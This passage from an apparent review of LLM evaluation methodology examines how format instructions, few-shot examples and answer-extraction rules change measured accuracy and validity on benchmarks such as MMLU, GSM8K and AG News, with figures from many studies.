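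| Llama 2 13B | Valid | 76.3% | 86.9% | 96.6% | 98.3% |
| | Right among valid | 75% | 73% | 77% | 76% |

For the two OpenAI models, the instruction alone brought the validity rate to 99.4%, which the paper's main text gives as 100%. Adding five examples then changed overall accuracy by less than a point. This fits the Bayesian account's prediction that instructions and examples can substitute for each other. Accuracy among valid answers barely changes. The largest exception is ChatGPT's five-point rise, which comes mostly from the same two paraphrase datasets whose figures don't add up.

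The instruction helped Llama 2 much less. Listing the topics in the prompt raised its validity rate on AG News only from 78.8% to 80.3%. Five examples raised it to 93.5%, and the two together raised it to 99.3%. An evaluator testing a model that follows instructions poorly still has a good reason to include examples.

The instruction also raised GPT-3.5 Instruct's share of false valid answers on AG News from 8.8% under the basic prompt, which did not list the topics, to 15.4%.

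Long and colleagues did improve the choice among labels when they selected the examples whose text was most similar to the test item. Discrimination rose from 0.9 to 4.2 points for ChatGPT and from −1.8 to 2.1 for Mistral. The validity rate hardly changed for ChatGPT and rose by about 1.5 points for Mistral. Similar texts tend to share a label, so part of the gain in discrimination may come from copying the label of a similar example.

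### Eight examples with one label

Prompts with random or wrong labels usually still show several of the possible labels. Liu tested prompts in which every example has the same label. In the main task, a model reads a short description and names the animal, as in "barks, fetches sticks: dog". The prompt has eight examples, all labelled "cat", and the test item describes a dog. The comparison prompt has four examples of each label. Liu counts an answer as right if "dog" has a higher probability than "cat", so again no answer can be invalid.

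Six base models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters scored between 0% and 12% on the dog items when every example was labeled "cat", compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced. Three of the models were also tested on tasks with the labels positive/negative, hot/cold and big/small, and they lost between 64 and 100 points on each of the four tasks. The largest model, Qwen3-8B, still scored 42% with seven "cat" labels and one "dog", but 0% with eight "cat" labels.

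The effect of the exception depends on its position. One correctly labelled "dog" example raised accuracy from 0% to 100% when it came just before the test item, but had no effect at the start of the prompt. Liu therefore recommends ending a prompt with a correct example whose label differs from the others. That would stop the collapse, but because base models have a recency bias, it could also shift answers toward the last label.

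A four-way version with dog, cat, bird and fish gave the same result. Accuracy was 78% to 92% with balanced examples and 0% in all three models tested when the examples shared one wrong label.

This version also shows unusually clearly that examples can make a model far more likely to write the correct label but worse at distinguishing it from the other labels. With no examples, the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 gave the correct animal a probability of 0.2%, but ranked it above the other three 95% of the time. With balanced examples, the probability rose to 56%, but the model ranked the correct animal first only 78% of the time.

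Liu argues that models treat the labels in the examples as a complete list of possible answers. The main evidence is that a mix of nonsense labels such as "foo" and "vex" received 42% to 67% of the probability, while "dog" received less than 0.2%. But in the four-way task, "dog" had about the same probability with no examples, so the nonsense labels may simply have failed to raise it.

Showing a label in the examples clearly makes it more likely, but another of Liu's own results shows that leaving one out does not always exclude it. When the examples showed only cat, bird and fish, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3-8B still assigned "dog" 35% and 41% of the probability on dog items, and ranked it first nearly half the time. Pythia, a 1-billion-parameter base model, assigned it 3.5%.

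One test of how closely models copy the form of their examples used the labels "very positive" and "very negative". The examples raised the probability that the answer began with "very" from less than 0.1% to between 74% and 98%, whether the labels were balanced or all the same. When they were all the same, models usually copied the second word too. So a model can learn the wording of an answer from its examples even when their labels lead it to the wrong choice.

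### Looking inside the model

A model that gives a wrong final answer may still have computed the right one at an earlier stage. Two techniques help test this, and both depend on the structure of a transformer, the type of network behind these models. A transformer processes text through a stack of layers. Every token position has a list of numbers, called its hidden state, and each layer adds to it. After the last layer, a fixed matrix converts the hidden state at the end of the prompt into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

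The first technique, the logit lens, applies that final conversion early. The researcher stops after some layer ℓ, takes the hidden state h at the last position and computes

scores after layer ℓ = W × LayerNorm(h after layer ℓ),

where W is the model's own final matrix and LayerNorm is the rescaling step that normally comes before it. Comparing the scores for the permitted labels shows which one the model would pick if the remaining layers did nothing. Repeating this for each layer shows where the preference changes. The method needs no extra training, but it assumes that middle layers encode answers in the same way as the last one, which is only roughly true.

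In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) used the logit lens to read predictions from the intermediate layers of 11 models on 14 text-classification datasets. They compared prompts with correctly labeled examples to prompts with up to 40 examples whose labels followed a fixed wrong rule. Accuracy was similar for both in the early layers, then diverged sharply. In GPT-J, the split came between layers 13 and 14 on nearly every dataset. In later layers, accuracy tended to keep rising with correct labels but fell with wrong ones.

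Switching off GPT-J's layers after the sixteenth raised its average accuracy from 37.4% to 47.7% when the examples had wrong labels, and lowered it by only 1.5 points when the labels were correct. GPT-J gained the most from this change, which raised accuracy with wrong labels by less than 3 points in GPT-2 XL and less than 1 point in GPT-NeoX.

They traced part of the effect to attention heads, the components of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. Some late heads in GPT-J attend to the labels of earlier examples in the same class as the test item and raise the probability of those labels. Switching off five of these heads, about 1% of all heads, closed an average of 38.9% of the gap between prompts with correct labels and prompts with wrong ones. Switching off five random heads made little difference. This is stronger evidence than the logit lens provides, because it comes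 from changing the model and measuring the result.

Liu found a similar pattern in Llama 3.2 1B. According to the logit lens, layers 9 to 11 preferred "dog" on almost every dog item, even when all the examples said "cat". By layer 14, accuracy had fallen to 0%. Liu reads this as the model working out the correct answer and then overriding it. However, accuracy with balanced labels also fell, from almost 100% to 49%, so the upper layers reduced accuracy in both cases. The test also used only dog items, so a middle layer that always preferred "dog" would have scored 100%. Halawi and colleagues avoid that problem by testing all the classes and correcting for a constant preference.

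Activation patching, the second technique, moves part of one computation into another. Liu's main experiment used Pythia and worked as follows:

1. Run the model on a prompt with balanced labels and a dog item, and save what the attention heads in each layer add at the last position.
2. Run it on the same item with eight "cat" labels.
3. During this second run, replace the attention output of layers 7, 10 and 11 with the saved values.
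4. Let the rest of the model continue as normal, and record the new probability of "dog".

That probability was 0.048 with eight "cat" labels, 0.443 with balanced labels and 0.431 after patching. Recovery is the share of the lost probability that patching restores:

(0.431 − 0.048) / (0.443 − 0.048) = 97%.

Liu reports 98.4%, a small difference that probably comes from averaging over individual items. By either figure, replacing the attention output in three of the sixteen layers undid nearly all the effect of the repeated label. These percentages are not the patched model's accuracy, since even the balanced prompt gave "dog" less than half the probability.

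The result also does not show that only these layers can produce the effect. Switching off the heads that seemed most responsible did not reduce it, which suggests that other parts of the model can produce it too. In Llama 3.2 1B, patching three layers recovered only 42% and patching five recovered 89%. An evaluator can't use these findings to repair a hosted model, but they suggest that some false valid answers come from copying a label rather than from missing knowledge.

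### Chat models and base models

Long and colleagues also tested examples that all share one label. They report that such examples make a chat model less likely to answer with a label from the label set, which seems to contradict Liu's result that base models consistently gave the one label they had seen.

The studies match most closely in a version where Long and colleagues drew all five examples from classes other than the correct one. In a two-label test, this means all five examples carry the same label, which is wrong for the test item. On SST-2, the results showed nothing like Liu's collapse. Between 68% and 95% of answers were valid, depending on the model, and at least 94% of each model's valid answers were correct. These rates come from adding the study's published changes to its zero-shot figures.

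On a set of tweets labelled "hate" or "non-hate", ChatGPT gave valid answers to 99.9% of items when the examples had mixed labels, but to only about 25% when every example was labelled "non-hate". Most of the valid answers were still correct. One simple explanation is that the examples never showed the model how to write the other label. Long and colleagues print a reply that says "Hate Speech", which their script does not recognise.

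Much of the contradiction therefore comes from how each study measured answers, since only the models that Long and colleagues tested could answer outside the label set. Measurement does not explain all of it, because a comparison of "dog" and "cat" could still have favoured "dog". Chat models can also be affected. On RTE, a two-label entailment test, Llama 2's accuracy among valid answers fell from 78% to about 50% with this version.

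The chat template also seems to matter. When Liu gave two instruction-tuned models the examples as plain text, without a template, accuracy was 52 to 87 points lower with one label than with balanced labels. With chat templates, the loss shrank to 18 points for Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, while Qwen2.5 7B Instruct was more accurate with one label than with balanced labels. Nobody has explained the Qwen result, and two models that behave this differently are too few to support a general rule.

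Other evidence also suggests that instruction tuning reduces the problem without removing it. *Beyond Performance* (2024) tested Llama 2 and Mistral models with eight examples and found that an uneven mix of labels mattered little unless extreme, and less after instruction tuning. In *BiasICL* (2025), models reading medical images diagnosed a condition more often as more of their examples showed it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer so often on one set of chest X-rays that the researchers left it out of that comparison, another case in which a chat model's problem was failing to give valid answers.

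Models can also give mostly one answer when the labels in the examples are balanced. In *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, Guo and Yuan (2026) gave models eight examples with alternating labels, using 20 pairs of label words. Llama 3 8B Instruct gave mostly one answer, regardless of the text, for 13 of the 18 pairs they could score, and Qwen3.5 9B Base did so for 7 of 20. Many of the pairs, such as "fast" and "slow" for film reviews, have no natural connection to the task, but Llama 3 also answered "positive" 91% of the time when the labels were "positive" and "negative", and was right only about half the time.

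That is hard to reconcile with the 92.5% that Krishna Kumar measured on the same dataset with a slightly newer Llama model of the same size. The prompts may explain the difference, because Krishna Kumar's began with an instruction that named both labels, while Guo and Yuan's contained only sentences, the word "Answer:" and a label. If so, the instruction both kept answers valid and stopped the model from giving the same answer every time. Nobody has yet tested this by adding the instruction to Guo and Yuan's prompts.

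It is unknown how far these results apply to the strongest current models. Liu's largest model has 8 billion parameters, the animal descriptions are a few words long, and nearly all the labels are single tokens. A current chat model could well treat eight dogs labelled "cat" as a mistake or as a deliberate rule, and either interpretation would change its answer. Liu scored only the next token and Krishna Kumar allowed three tokens, so their models had no chance to reason about the examples before answering. A useful next experiment would give a current model a chat template, a format instruction and enough tokens to reason before answering, and record invalid and false answers separately as the labels change.

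## Experiments on format instructions and examples in multiple-choice and mathematics tests

In 2023, two scores for the base model LLaMA-65B on MMLU, a four-option exam, differed by about 15 percentage points. Meta, which developed the model, had published the higher score, and the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, listed the lower one. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compares three programs that run the test. All three put five solved examples before each question and use prompts that differ only in details, such as a line naming the subject, but they read the model's answer in different ways.

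The original program by Hendrycks and colleagues uses first-token scoring. HELM, Stanford University's evaluation suite, has the model write its answer and checks it against the correct letter. The LM Evaluation Harness, from the non-profit EleutherAI, compared the probabilities of whole answer options, such as "C. The second pharyngeal arch".

| Model | Original: probability of each letter | HELM: written letter | Harness: probability of each whole option |
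|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

LLaMA-65B scored below Falcon-40B on the Harness but above it under the other two methods. GPT-NeoX-20B scored 7 points higher on the Harness than under the other methods, where it did about as well as guessing. Perhaps weak models can pick out a plausible phrase before they can match it to a letter.

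LLaMA-65B's scores in the first two columns are nearly identical. HELM would have marked invalid replies as wrong, so the five examples seem to have kept nearly all of this model's answers valid. The examples did not make the third score comparable with the other two. EleutherAI's contributors later changed the Harness to match the original program.

### When the first token and the written answer disagree

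First-token scoring suits a base model that has just seen five single-letter answers. A chat model may start its reply with "Sure" or refuse to answer, and the most probable letter at that position may differ from the one it then chooses. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured how often the first-token answer differs from the written one in six chat models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families. They used MMLU and 414 survey questions about public issues, and asked each question ten times with the options in different orders. They trained a classifier on hand-labelled replies to identify the answer in each written reply.

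The instruction had four versions. The mildest asked the model to select one of the listed options. The next also told it to give only a single letter, and the strictest told it to start its answer with a single letter. The fourth showed a template with a placeholder question and options called "Option 1" to "Option 3", ending in "Answer: C".

On the survey questions, the first token did not match the written answer in up to 66.2% of cases for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and in as few as 13.3% for the 70-billion-parameter version. Some mismatches came from refusals, which are common on opinion questions. The strictest wording produced fewer mismatches than the mildest in five of the six models.

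The template produced more disagreement between first-token and written answers than the strictest instruction did in five models, because first-token scoring picked up the letter C from the template. For Llama 2 70B, first-token scoring chose C about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% under the strictest instruction, while the written answers were spread more evenly. When Wang and colleagues changed the last line to "Answer: A/B/C", both the first tokens and the written answers shifted toward A and B. The template contains no solved question, so the C can't have given the model any information about the task. A placeholder such as "Answer: [label]" would at least give the model no letter to copy.

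Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) followed this up in *Look at the Text* with Gemma 7B and three of the earlier models. The table combines the MMLU results from both papers. Every prompt asked for only a single letter.

| Model | First token and written answer disagree | Accuracy by first token | Accuracy by written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 30.2% | 50.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 43.1% |
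| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 53.9% | 55.6% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 65.9% | 66.3% |

Gemma's 20-point gap arose because it usually began its reply with "Answer:", which made the letter the third token. Llama 2 began with a space, so its letter came second. Reading the third token for Gemma and the second for Llama 2 made the scores slightly more stable, but still less stable than those from the written answers. Mixtral's two accuracies, in the last row, are almost equal, although its first token and its written answer disagree on one question in eleven. Similar accuracies therefore don't show that two methods produce the same answers.

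First-token scoring can also credit a model with answers it refused to give. Llama 2 7B declined every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject, but the method still returned a letter for each one.

Newer chat models have related problems. Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and von der Wense (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, studied the space after "Answer:" in 15 models with up to 72 billion parameters. On MMLU, every model did better when the space was part of the scored letter's token than when it ended the prompt, and the top model changed from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct to Qwen 2.5 72B.

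Adding five examples did not remove the effect. For Llama 3.1 8B, moving the space raised accuracy from 61.5% to 63.9% without examples and from 63.9% to 65.8% with them. Moving the space alone therefore raised accuracy as much as adding the examples alone did.

A prompt can also contain conflicting format instructions. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models to forecast how many of a hundred readers would get a reading question right, choosing from 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The prompt quoted the question in full, including its instruction to answer with A, B, C or D. For Qwen3 4B, the most probable first token was one of those letters in 118 of 120 cases, and the five permitted numbers together typically had a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵. Renormalising the probabilities of those numbers still produced a forecast that looked ordinary.

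Across three Qwen3 models, the forecasts ranked easy and hard cases no better than chance. Deleting the quoted instruction stopped the models from starting with a letter. Beginning the reply for them with "Out of 100 such readers, about" also helped, raising the chance that a correctly answered case ranked above an incorrectly answered one from 49% to 62%. Guo and colleagues found a similar design in 27 of 131 grader configurations in OpenCompass, a current evaluation toolkit. Those configurations quote a lettered question and then read the grader's first A or B.

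### Four prompts and three ways of reading the reply

Molfese and colleagues varied the prompt and the method of extracting answers together. They tested eight instruction-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, at temperature 0 and a limit of 512 tokens per reply. The main test was MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of 5,700 MMLU questions.

One prompt had no format instruction. A second instructed the model to reason and then finish with a line containing "Answer:" and a label. A third instructed it to write only that line. The last prompt also had no format instruction, but it included five solved questions as earlier turns of the conversation.

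The researchers extracted answers using 18 text patterns, first-token scoring, and xFinder, a pair of language models trained to find the answer in a reply. Four people also read 1,000 replies, 250 from each prompt, and recorded the answer they thought the model intended. The agreement figures below are Cohen's kappa values, where 0 is chance agreement and 100 is perfect agreement. The share of replies in which people found no valid answer is summed from the published counts.

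| Measure | No format set | Reasoning, then label | Format instruction | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people: text patterns | 90.7 | 84.3 | 97.9 | 97.3 |
| Agreement with people: first token | 74.7 | – | 94.1 | 90.4 |
| Agreement with people: xFinder, 8B version | 95.8 | 89.7 | 98.4 | 97.3 |
| Text patterns find no label | 5.5% | 8.2% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| People find no valid answer | 6.4% | 11.6% | 2.0% | 3.2% |
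| Accuracy by text patterns | 57.8% | 57.6% | 57.7% | 60.3% |
| Accuracy by xFinder | 59.7% | 60.3% | 58.0% | 60.7% |

The instruction and the examples made answers much easier to read, by about the same amount. The prompt that asked for reasoning produced the most unreadable replies, even though it also specified the final line. People found no valid answer in 29 of its 250 replies, 10 of which had reached the length limit.

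When text patterns extracted the answers, the format instruction did not change overall accuracy, because two effects cancelled out. The share of replies with a label rose from 94.5% to 99.4%, while accuracy among those replies fell from 61.2% to 58.0%. xFinder's results suggest that the instruction also turned some correct answers into wrong ones. If it had changed no answers, nearly all the newly readable ones would have had to be wrong. But in the replies to the unconstrained prompt, xFinder found enough correct answers missed by the patterns to raise accuracy by 1.9 points. Measured with xFinder, the instruction lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. Seven of the eight models lost accuracy, and Mistral 7B gained one point.

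This estimate depends on an extractor that sometimes answers the question itself. In a separate check, Molfese and colleagues gave xFinder texts that listed all the options without choosing one. On MMLU-Redux, the 8B version still returned a label in 15% to 59% of cases, depending on the text, and 68% to 75% of those labels were correct. It also flagged only 1.9% of replies that the researchers had altered so that the reasoning supported one option and the conclusion gave another.

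As a rough estimate, if four options are about equally common, a kappa of 95.8 means that xFinder and people disagreed on about 3.2% of the unconstrained replies, and a kappa of 98.4 means that they disagreed on about 1.2% of the replies given with the format instruction. In the worst case, if xFinder supplied its own answer in all of these disagreements and was right 70% of the time, it would have inflated the two accuracies by 2.2 and 0.8 points. That difference would account for most of the 1.7-point loss. So the instruction probably lowered these models' accuracy somewhat, but the average loss is small and uncertain.

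The loss of accuracy also varied by subject. Measured with xFinder, it was 2.5 points on the science and mathematics questions and zero on the humanities questions. This pattern is consistent with the instruction harming accuracy by stopping a model from working through a problem before it answers. However, the comparison between subjects is only suggestive, because the published averages for all four subject groups are below the overall average, which is impossible if the groups together cover the whole test. On the other two tests, the loss was 1.6 points for ARC-Challenge and zero for OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions.

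All eight models scored higher with examples than with the instruction, by 1.0 to 5.4 points, even though both produced short answers. The examples must therefore have done more than make answers readable. The experiment can't identify what else they did, because they differed from the instruction in content, length and place in the conversation, and no prompt combined the two. Llama 2 7B gained the most and Phi-3.5-mini the least, so the average probably overstates the benefit for newer models.

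### Mathematics answers that the extractor missed

In mathematics tests, models are often shown a few problems with worked solutions, usually called chain-of-thought examples, so that they also reason step by step. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* that much of the benefit of these examples, which once seemed essential here too, came from an extraction error on one popular test.

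The test was GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school word problems. Every prompt asked the model to reason and put its final answer in a box, using a LaTeX command. The extractor in OpenCompass took the last number in the reply. This rule can fail if, for instance, the model adds a remark containing another number after the boxed answer. When the prompt included examples, replies usually ended as the examples did, with "So the answer is" and a number, and the rule worked more often.

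With the original answer extractor, most of the newer models scored higher with eight examples than with none. When Cheng and colleagues extracted the boxed number instead, the prompt without examples scored higher. This first comparison was unfair because they corrected the extraction only for that prompt. They then applied the correction to every prompt and tried seven ways of choosing the examples. In strong models, prompts with examples still mostly scored no higher than the prompt without them. The models tested included Qwen2.5 versions with up to 72 billion parameters and Llama 3 versions with up to 70 billion.

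Masking parts of the examples showed more clearly what they had contributed under the original extractor. Replacing the questions with "xxx" lowered scores a little. Replacing the reasoning as well lowered them further, but the closing phrase alone still helped. When the researchers masked that too, scores fell back to about the level without examples. Much of the examples' benefit came from this one phrase, repeated eight times, and a format instruction with a matching extractor could have provided that benefit instead.

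However, older and very small models (Llama 2 7B, the first Qwen 7B and the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2) improved with examples even after the correction, so the worked solutions seem to have helped them with the mathematics.

Cheng and colleagues go further and argue that strong models largely ignore the examples, citing low attention weights on the examples and scores that barely changed when they scrambled the text. But their own error counts are hard to reconcile with this. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B made 183 errors without examples and 182 with eight, but only 91 problems were wrong in both runs. Adding the examples therefore changed whether the answer was right on 183 problems, or 14% of the test, even though the total score barely changed.

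The same kind of extraction error can distort comparisons between models. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, studied models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. This training rewards correct final answers and often teaches the model to box them. On one multiple-choice question, the original Qwen2.5 7B ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", while the trained version put the letter B in a box. An extractor that reads only boxes would find only the trained version's answer.

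On 500 ARC-Challenge questions, the measured gain from training was 30.6 points with that extractor, but 9.8 points when the same replies were scored with an extractor that reads answers stated in either form. Across four pairs of models and three multiple-choice tests, 82% of the gain measured with extractors from public code came from a change in where the models wrote their answers.

A format instruction only partly solved this. The share was 86% without an instruction to box the answer and still 79% with one, because the trained models followed the instruction more often than the originals did. A pair of larger models, with 32 billion parameters and a different training method, showed almost no such effect. The original model in that pair boxed its answers whenever instructed to. An instruction makes two models comparable only if both follow it about equally well.

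### Examples with reasoning models

Worked examples can lower the accuracy of reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave five such models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, long solutions to problems that closely resembled each test question. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had written the solutions.

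One example lowered accuracy by roughly 6% to 16% on AIME 2025, a difficult American school mathematics competition, and three lowered it by up to 35%. On the science test GPQA, one example lowered accuracy by 1% to 5% and three lowered it by 4% to 8%. According to the same paper, DeepSeek evaluates its reasoning models without examples because of this sensitivity.

The researchers think that models copy steps from a similar-looking example problem, but their main illustration does not support this. The test question asks about numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. The model concludes that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions must each add up to 18. The paper treats this as a mistake carried over from the example, but it is correct, because the digits total 36 and a number of this kind is divisible by 11 only if the two sums are equal. Accuracy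 partly recovered when the model reasoned with the example in view and then wrote its answer without it, which is better evidence for the researchers' explanation.

These examples were pages of reasoning, so the results don't show that five short questions, each followed by a letter answer, would do the same damage. The length of the reasoning in examples seems to matter in base models too. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), which describes a new base model, reports that longer worked solutions generally raised scores on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The developers left out the examples for harder problems because examples can limit how long a model reasons. Some other base models did much worse than the rest under that prompt.

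No single prompt is best for current open reasoning models either. Manik and Wang (2026), in *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models*, tested seven models on science, mathematics and truthfulness questions with three prompts. Gemma 4 26B achieved the best overall result without examples. A smaller Gemma 4 model came close, and its best prompt included worked examples. Phi-4-Reasoning failed some mathematics questions because the extractor could not find a final answer in its replies, so part of its low score reflects format.

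In their first version of one multiple-choice test, the correct answer was option A for all 500 questions, and the prompt allowed only the letters A to E. A model that always answered A would have scored 100%. After they shuffled the options and removed the limit on letters, the same model would have scored 23.8%.

Examples can still teach a strong model something when the instruction doesn't fully explain the task. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) describes a puzzle in which fruit names stand for points on a graph and the model has to name the point two steps to the right. GPT-6.1 Terra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.7 Plus all received a system message that listed the allowed fruit and asked for exactly one of them. Their accuracy rose substantially as the examples increased from 0 to 32, and GPT-6.1 Terra passed 80%.

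The list of answers was the same throughout, so the examples can't have helped by supplying it. The models ran with reasoning off or set to low and had at most 16 tokens per reply. They might need fewer examples if they had room to reason. The contrast with GSM8K still fits the Bayesian account, since the task is already clear from a school word problem but not from this puzzle.

### What the evaluation tools do by default

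Published scores often use the evaluation software's default number of examples, not one chosen for the model. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) lists the defaults in EleutherAI's Harness: zero for MMLU, ARC-Challenge, OpenBookQA and most other tests on the list; five for the leaderboard version of MMLU-Pro, a harder exam with up to ten options per question; and three for the leaderboard version of BBH, a set of reasoning tasks. The 2023 leaderboard used the same software with five examples for MMLU, so describing a score as "MMLU with the Harness" does not specify the prompt.

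Mai and Liang (2024) report in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* that the Claude 3 family of models replied in full sentences even after seeing five examples with single-letter answers. They kept the examples but had to add an instruction telling these models to answer "with only a single letter". Most other models did not receive this instruction. Using the same prompt for every model would not have given each an equal chance of producing a valid answer.

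Their scores were up to 5 points below those the developers had published. GPT-4, for instance, scored 82.4%, compared with the published 86.4%. Developers often used different prompts or model versions, so the difference does not measure the effect of the prompt alone.

Answer extractors also have default rules for replies that don't follow the requested format. The public code for MMLU-Pro first looks for the phrase "answer is" followed by a letter, then applies looser rules if the phrase is missing. According to *ABCD* (2026), most models used the requested phrase in over 95% of their replies, but two DeepSeek models used it in only about 70% to 80%. When its extractor found no answer, *ABCD* picked an option at random. This raises every model's validity rate to 100%, but with ten options, about nine in ten of the guesses are false valid answers.

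### How far the results carry over to larger models

Molfese and colleagues left out models above 8 billion parameters to save money and expected larger ones to behave similarly. In some model families, extraction failures become rarer with size. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, text patterns failed to extract an answer from 14.5% of Gemma 3 1B's replies to MMLU-Pro and 1.3% of Gemma 3 27B's. But the failure rate for Apertus, an open model, rose from 4.5% at 8 billion parameters to 12.3% at 70 billion, so checking the replies is more reliable than going by parameter count.

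The strongest models still make format errors when a task has a complicated answer sheet. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026) tests models on linguistics olympiad problems. A program compares lists of answers line by line, so a model can lose credit for a whole problem by omitting one line. Simple repairs to the replies, such as removing item labels, raised a Claude Opus model's score from 61.0 to 75.1 and GLM-5.2's from 30.5 to 45.0. These gains don't show how often such models make format errors on ordinary multiple-choice tests, where answering with a single letter is much easier.

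Model size matters less for results that come from extracting answers from the same replies in two ways. Lyu applied two extractors to one set of replies, so the model and prompt stayed fixed and the extractor caused the whole difference. This would be true for a model of any size, although the difference will vary. Comparisons between prompts are weaker evidence, since adding examples changes the prompt's length and content as well as the format it demonstrates. Cheng and colleagues came closest to separating these effects by masking the examples piece by piece in models of many sizes. But all their prompts asked for a boxed answer, so their results can't show the effect of the instruction itself.

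## Experiments on text classification and automated grading

In a multiple-choice test, the label is a letter that points to an answer printed in the prompt. When a model sorts documents or grades other models' answers, the label names a category, and categories often overlap, as business and technology news did in the Intuit story. Few-shot examples in these tasks might therefore show where the evaluator sets the boundaries between categories, as well as the form of an answer.

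### From no examples to eight

Dwivedi and Soni gave five chat models the same 200 AG News articles with 0, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 examples. Every prompt listed the four topics and asked for only the category name. The scores are macro-averaged F1, which gives the four topics equal weight. The F1 for a topic is 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of the model's uses of that label that are right, and recall R is the share of the topic's articles that the model labels correctly. The topics were about equally common in this sample, so macro-averaged F1 should be close to accuracy when nearly all answers are valid.

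| Model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.53 to 0.86 with one example, then fell to 0.55 with eight. Llama 3.3 70B had the best zero-shot score of the five models and fell to 0.64 with two examples. Gemini and GPT-4o-mini gained about 0.04 and 0.05 at their best shot counts, but with 200 articles these gains could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23 and 0.12). Picking the best of six scores on the same articles also exaggerates such gains.

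These results come from one dataset and, at each shot count, one set of examples in one order. Zhao and colleagues found that even the order of examples can change accuracy greatly, so the difference between two and three examples here may be due more to the particular examples than to their number. Dwivedi and Soni nevertheless sort the models into four types by how they respond to examples, and three of those types contain only one model.

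They also ordered the examples by topic. With one, two or three examples, at least one of the four topics never appears as a label, although the instruction still lists it. Models that favor labels they have seen might choose the missing topics too rarely, which could lower their scores. The results only partly fit this explanation. Llama 3.3 70B did better with one example, which leaves out three topics, than with two, which leave out two. Llama 3.1 8B also did well with one example. With five or eight examples, every topic can appear, but Llama 3.3 70B still scored about 0.12 below its zero-shot result. The paper doesn't include the examples or report how often each model chose each topic, so missing labels remain a possible cause of part of the drop in scores at low shot counts.

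### What the corrected extractor can still get wrong

Part of the original problem was a fault in the answer extractor. For Llama 3.3 70B, the first version found no label in 19.5% of replies to prompts without examples and in 76% of replies to prompts with five. With the corrected version, these rates fell to 0% and 2%, and the five-example score rose from 0.256 to 0.785. The paper's claim that the fault deflated scores "by up to 206%" comes from this increase, which is 206% of the lower score. Relative to the corrected score, the fault had reduced the result by about two thirds.

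The code as printed cannot have caused a gap that large. The second version can recover only labels that are other spellings of Science/Technology, and about a quarter of the articles belonged to that topic. Different code or some other change must have caused the published failure rates.

The corrected extractor may also have misread replies without counting them as failures. It returns the first topic word it finds, ignoring capitals. Dwivedi and Soni report that the model wrote longer replies as examples were added, and in a sentence, a phrase like "the world's largest chipmaker" would count as World. The twenty-token limit could then cut the reply off before the model named its choice. The extractor would also misread a reply that began by answering the examples, as Llama 2's often did for Long and colleagues. Dwivedi and Soni take the 0% failure rate at two examples as proof that the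 model really did classify worse, but it shows only that every reply contained a topic word, which may or may not have been the answer.

Dwivedi and Soni suggest that the smaller model collapsed at eight examples because the long prompt overwhelmed its context capacity. That is hard to believe, since eight AG News items come to a few hundred words and Llama 3.1 accepts about 128,000 tokens. Krishna Kumar reports a score of 85.6% for the same model and dataset, also with eight correctly labelled examples, but that score leaves out unrecognised replies. The two results would therefore be compatible if Llama 3.1 8B often gave no recognisable label in the newer study. Dwivedi and Soni give no failure rates for this model, so nobody can tell whether the first example taught it to sort news better or just to name a topic.

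### A prefix that cost hundreds of answers

Examples can also reduce validity, at least as the evaluator measures it. In *FLARE*, Madhavan, Antonie and Scott (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo label 900 texts from a collection of election misinformation by manipulation technique: discrediting, emotion, polarization, impersonation, conspiracy or trolling. Each reply had to consist of a category, a colon and a brief explanation. The researchers ran every prompt six times per text at temperature 1 and counted a text as a failure if none of the six replies was valid.

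| Prompt | Failures out of 900 | Due to format or an invented label |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions only | 13 | 0 |
| Two examples per category added | 476 | 337 |
| Formal definitions, guiding questions and one example per category | 44 | 0 |

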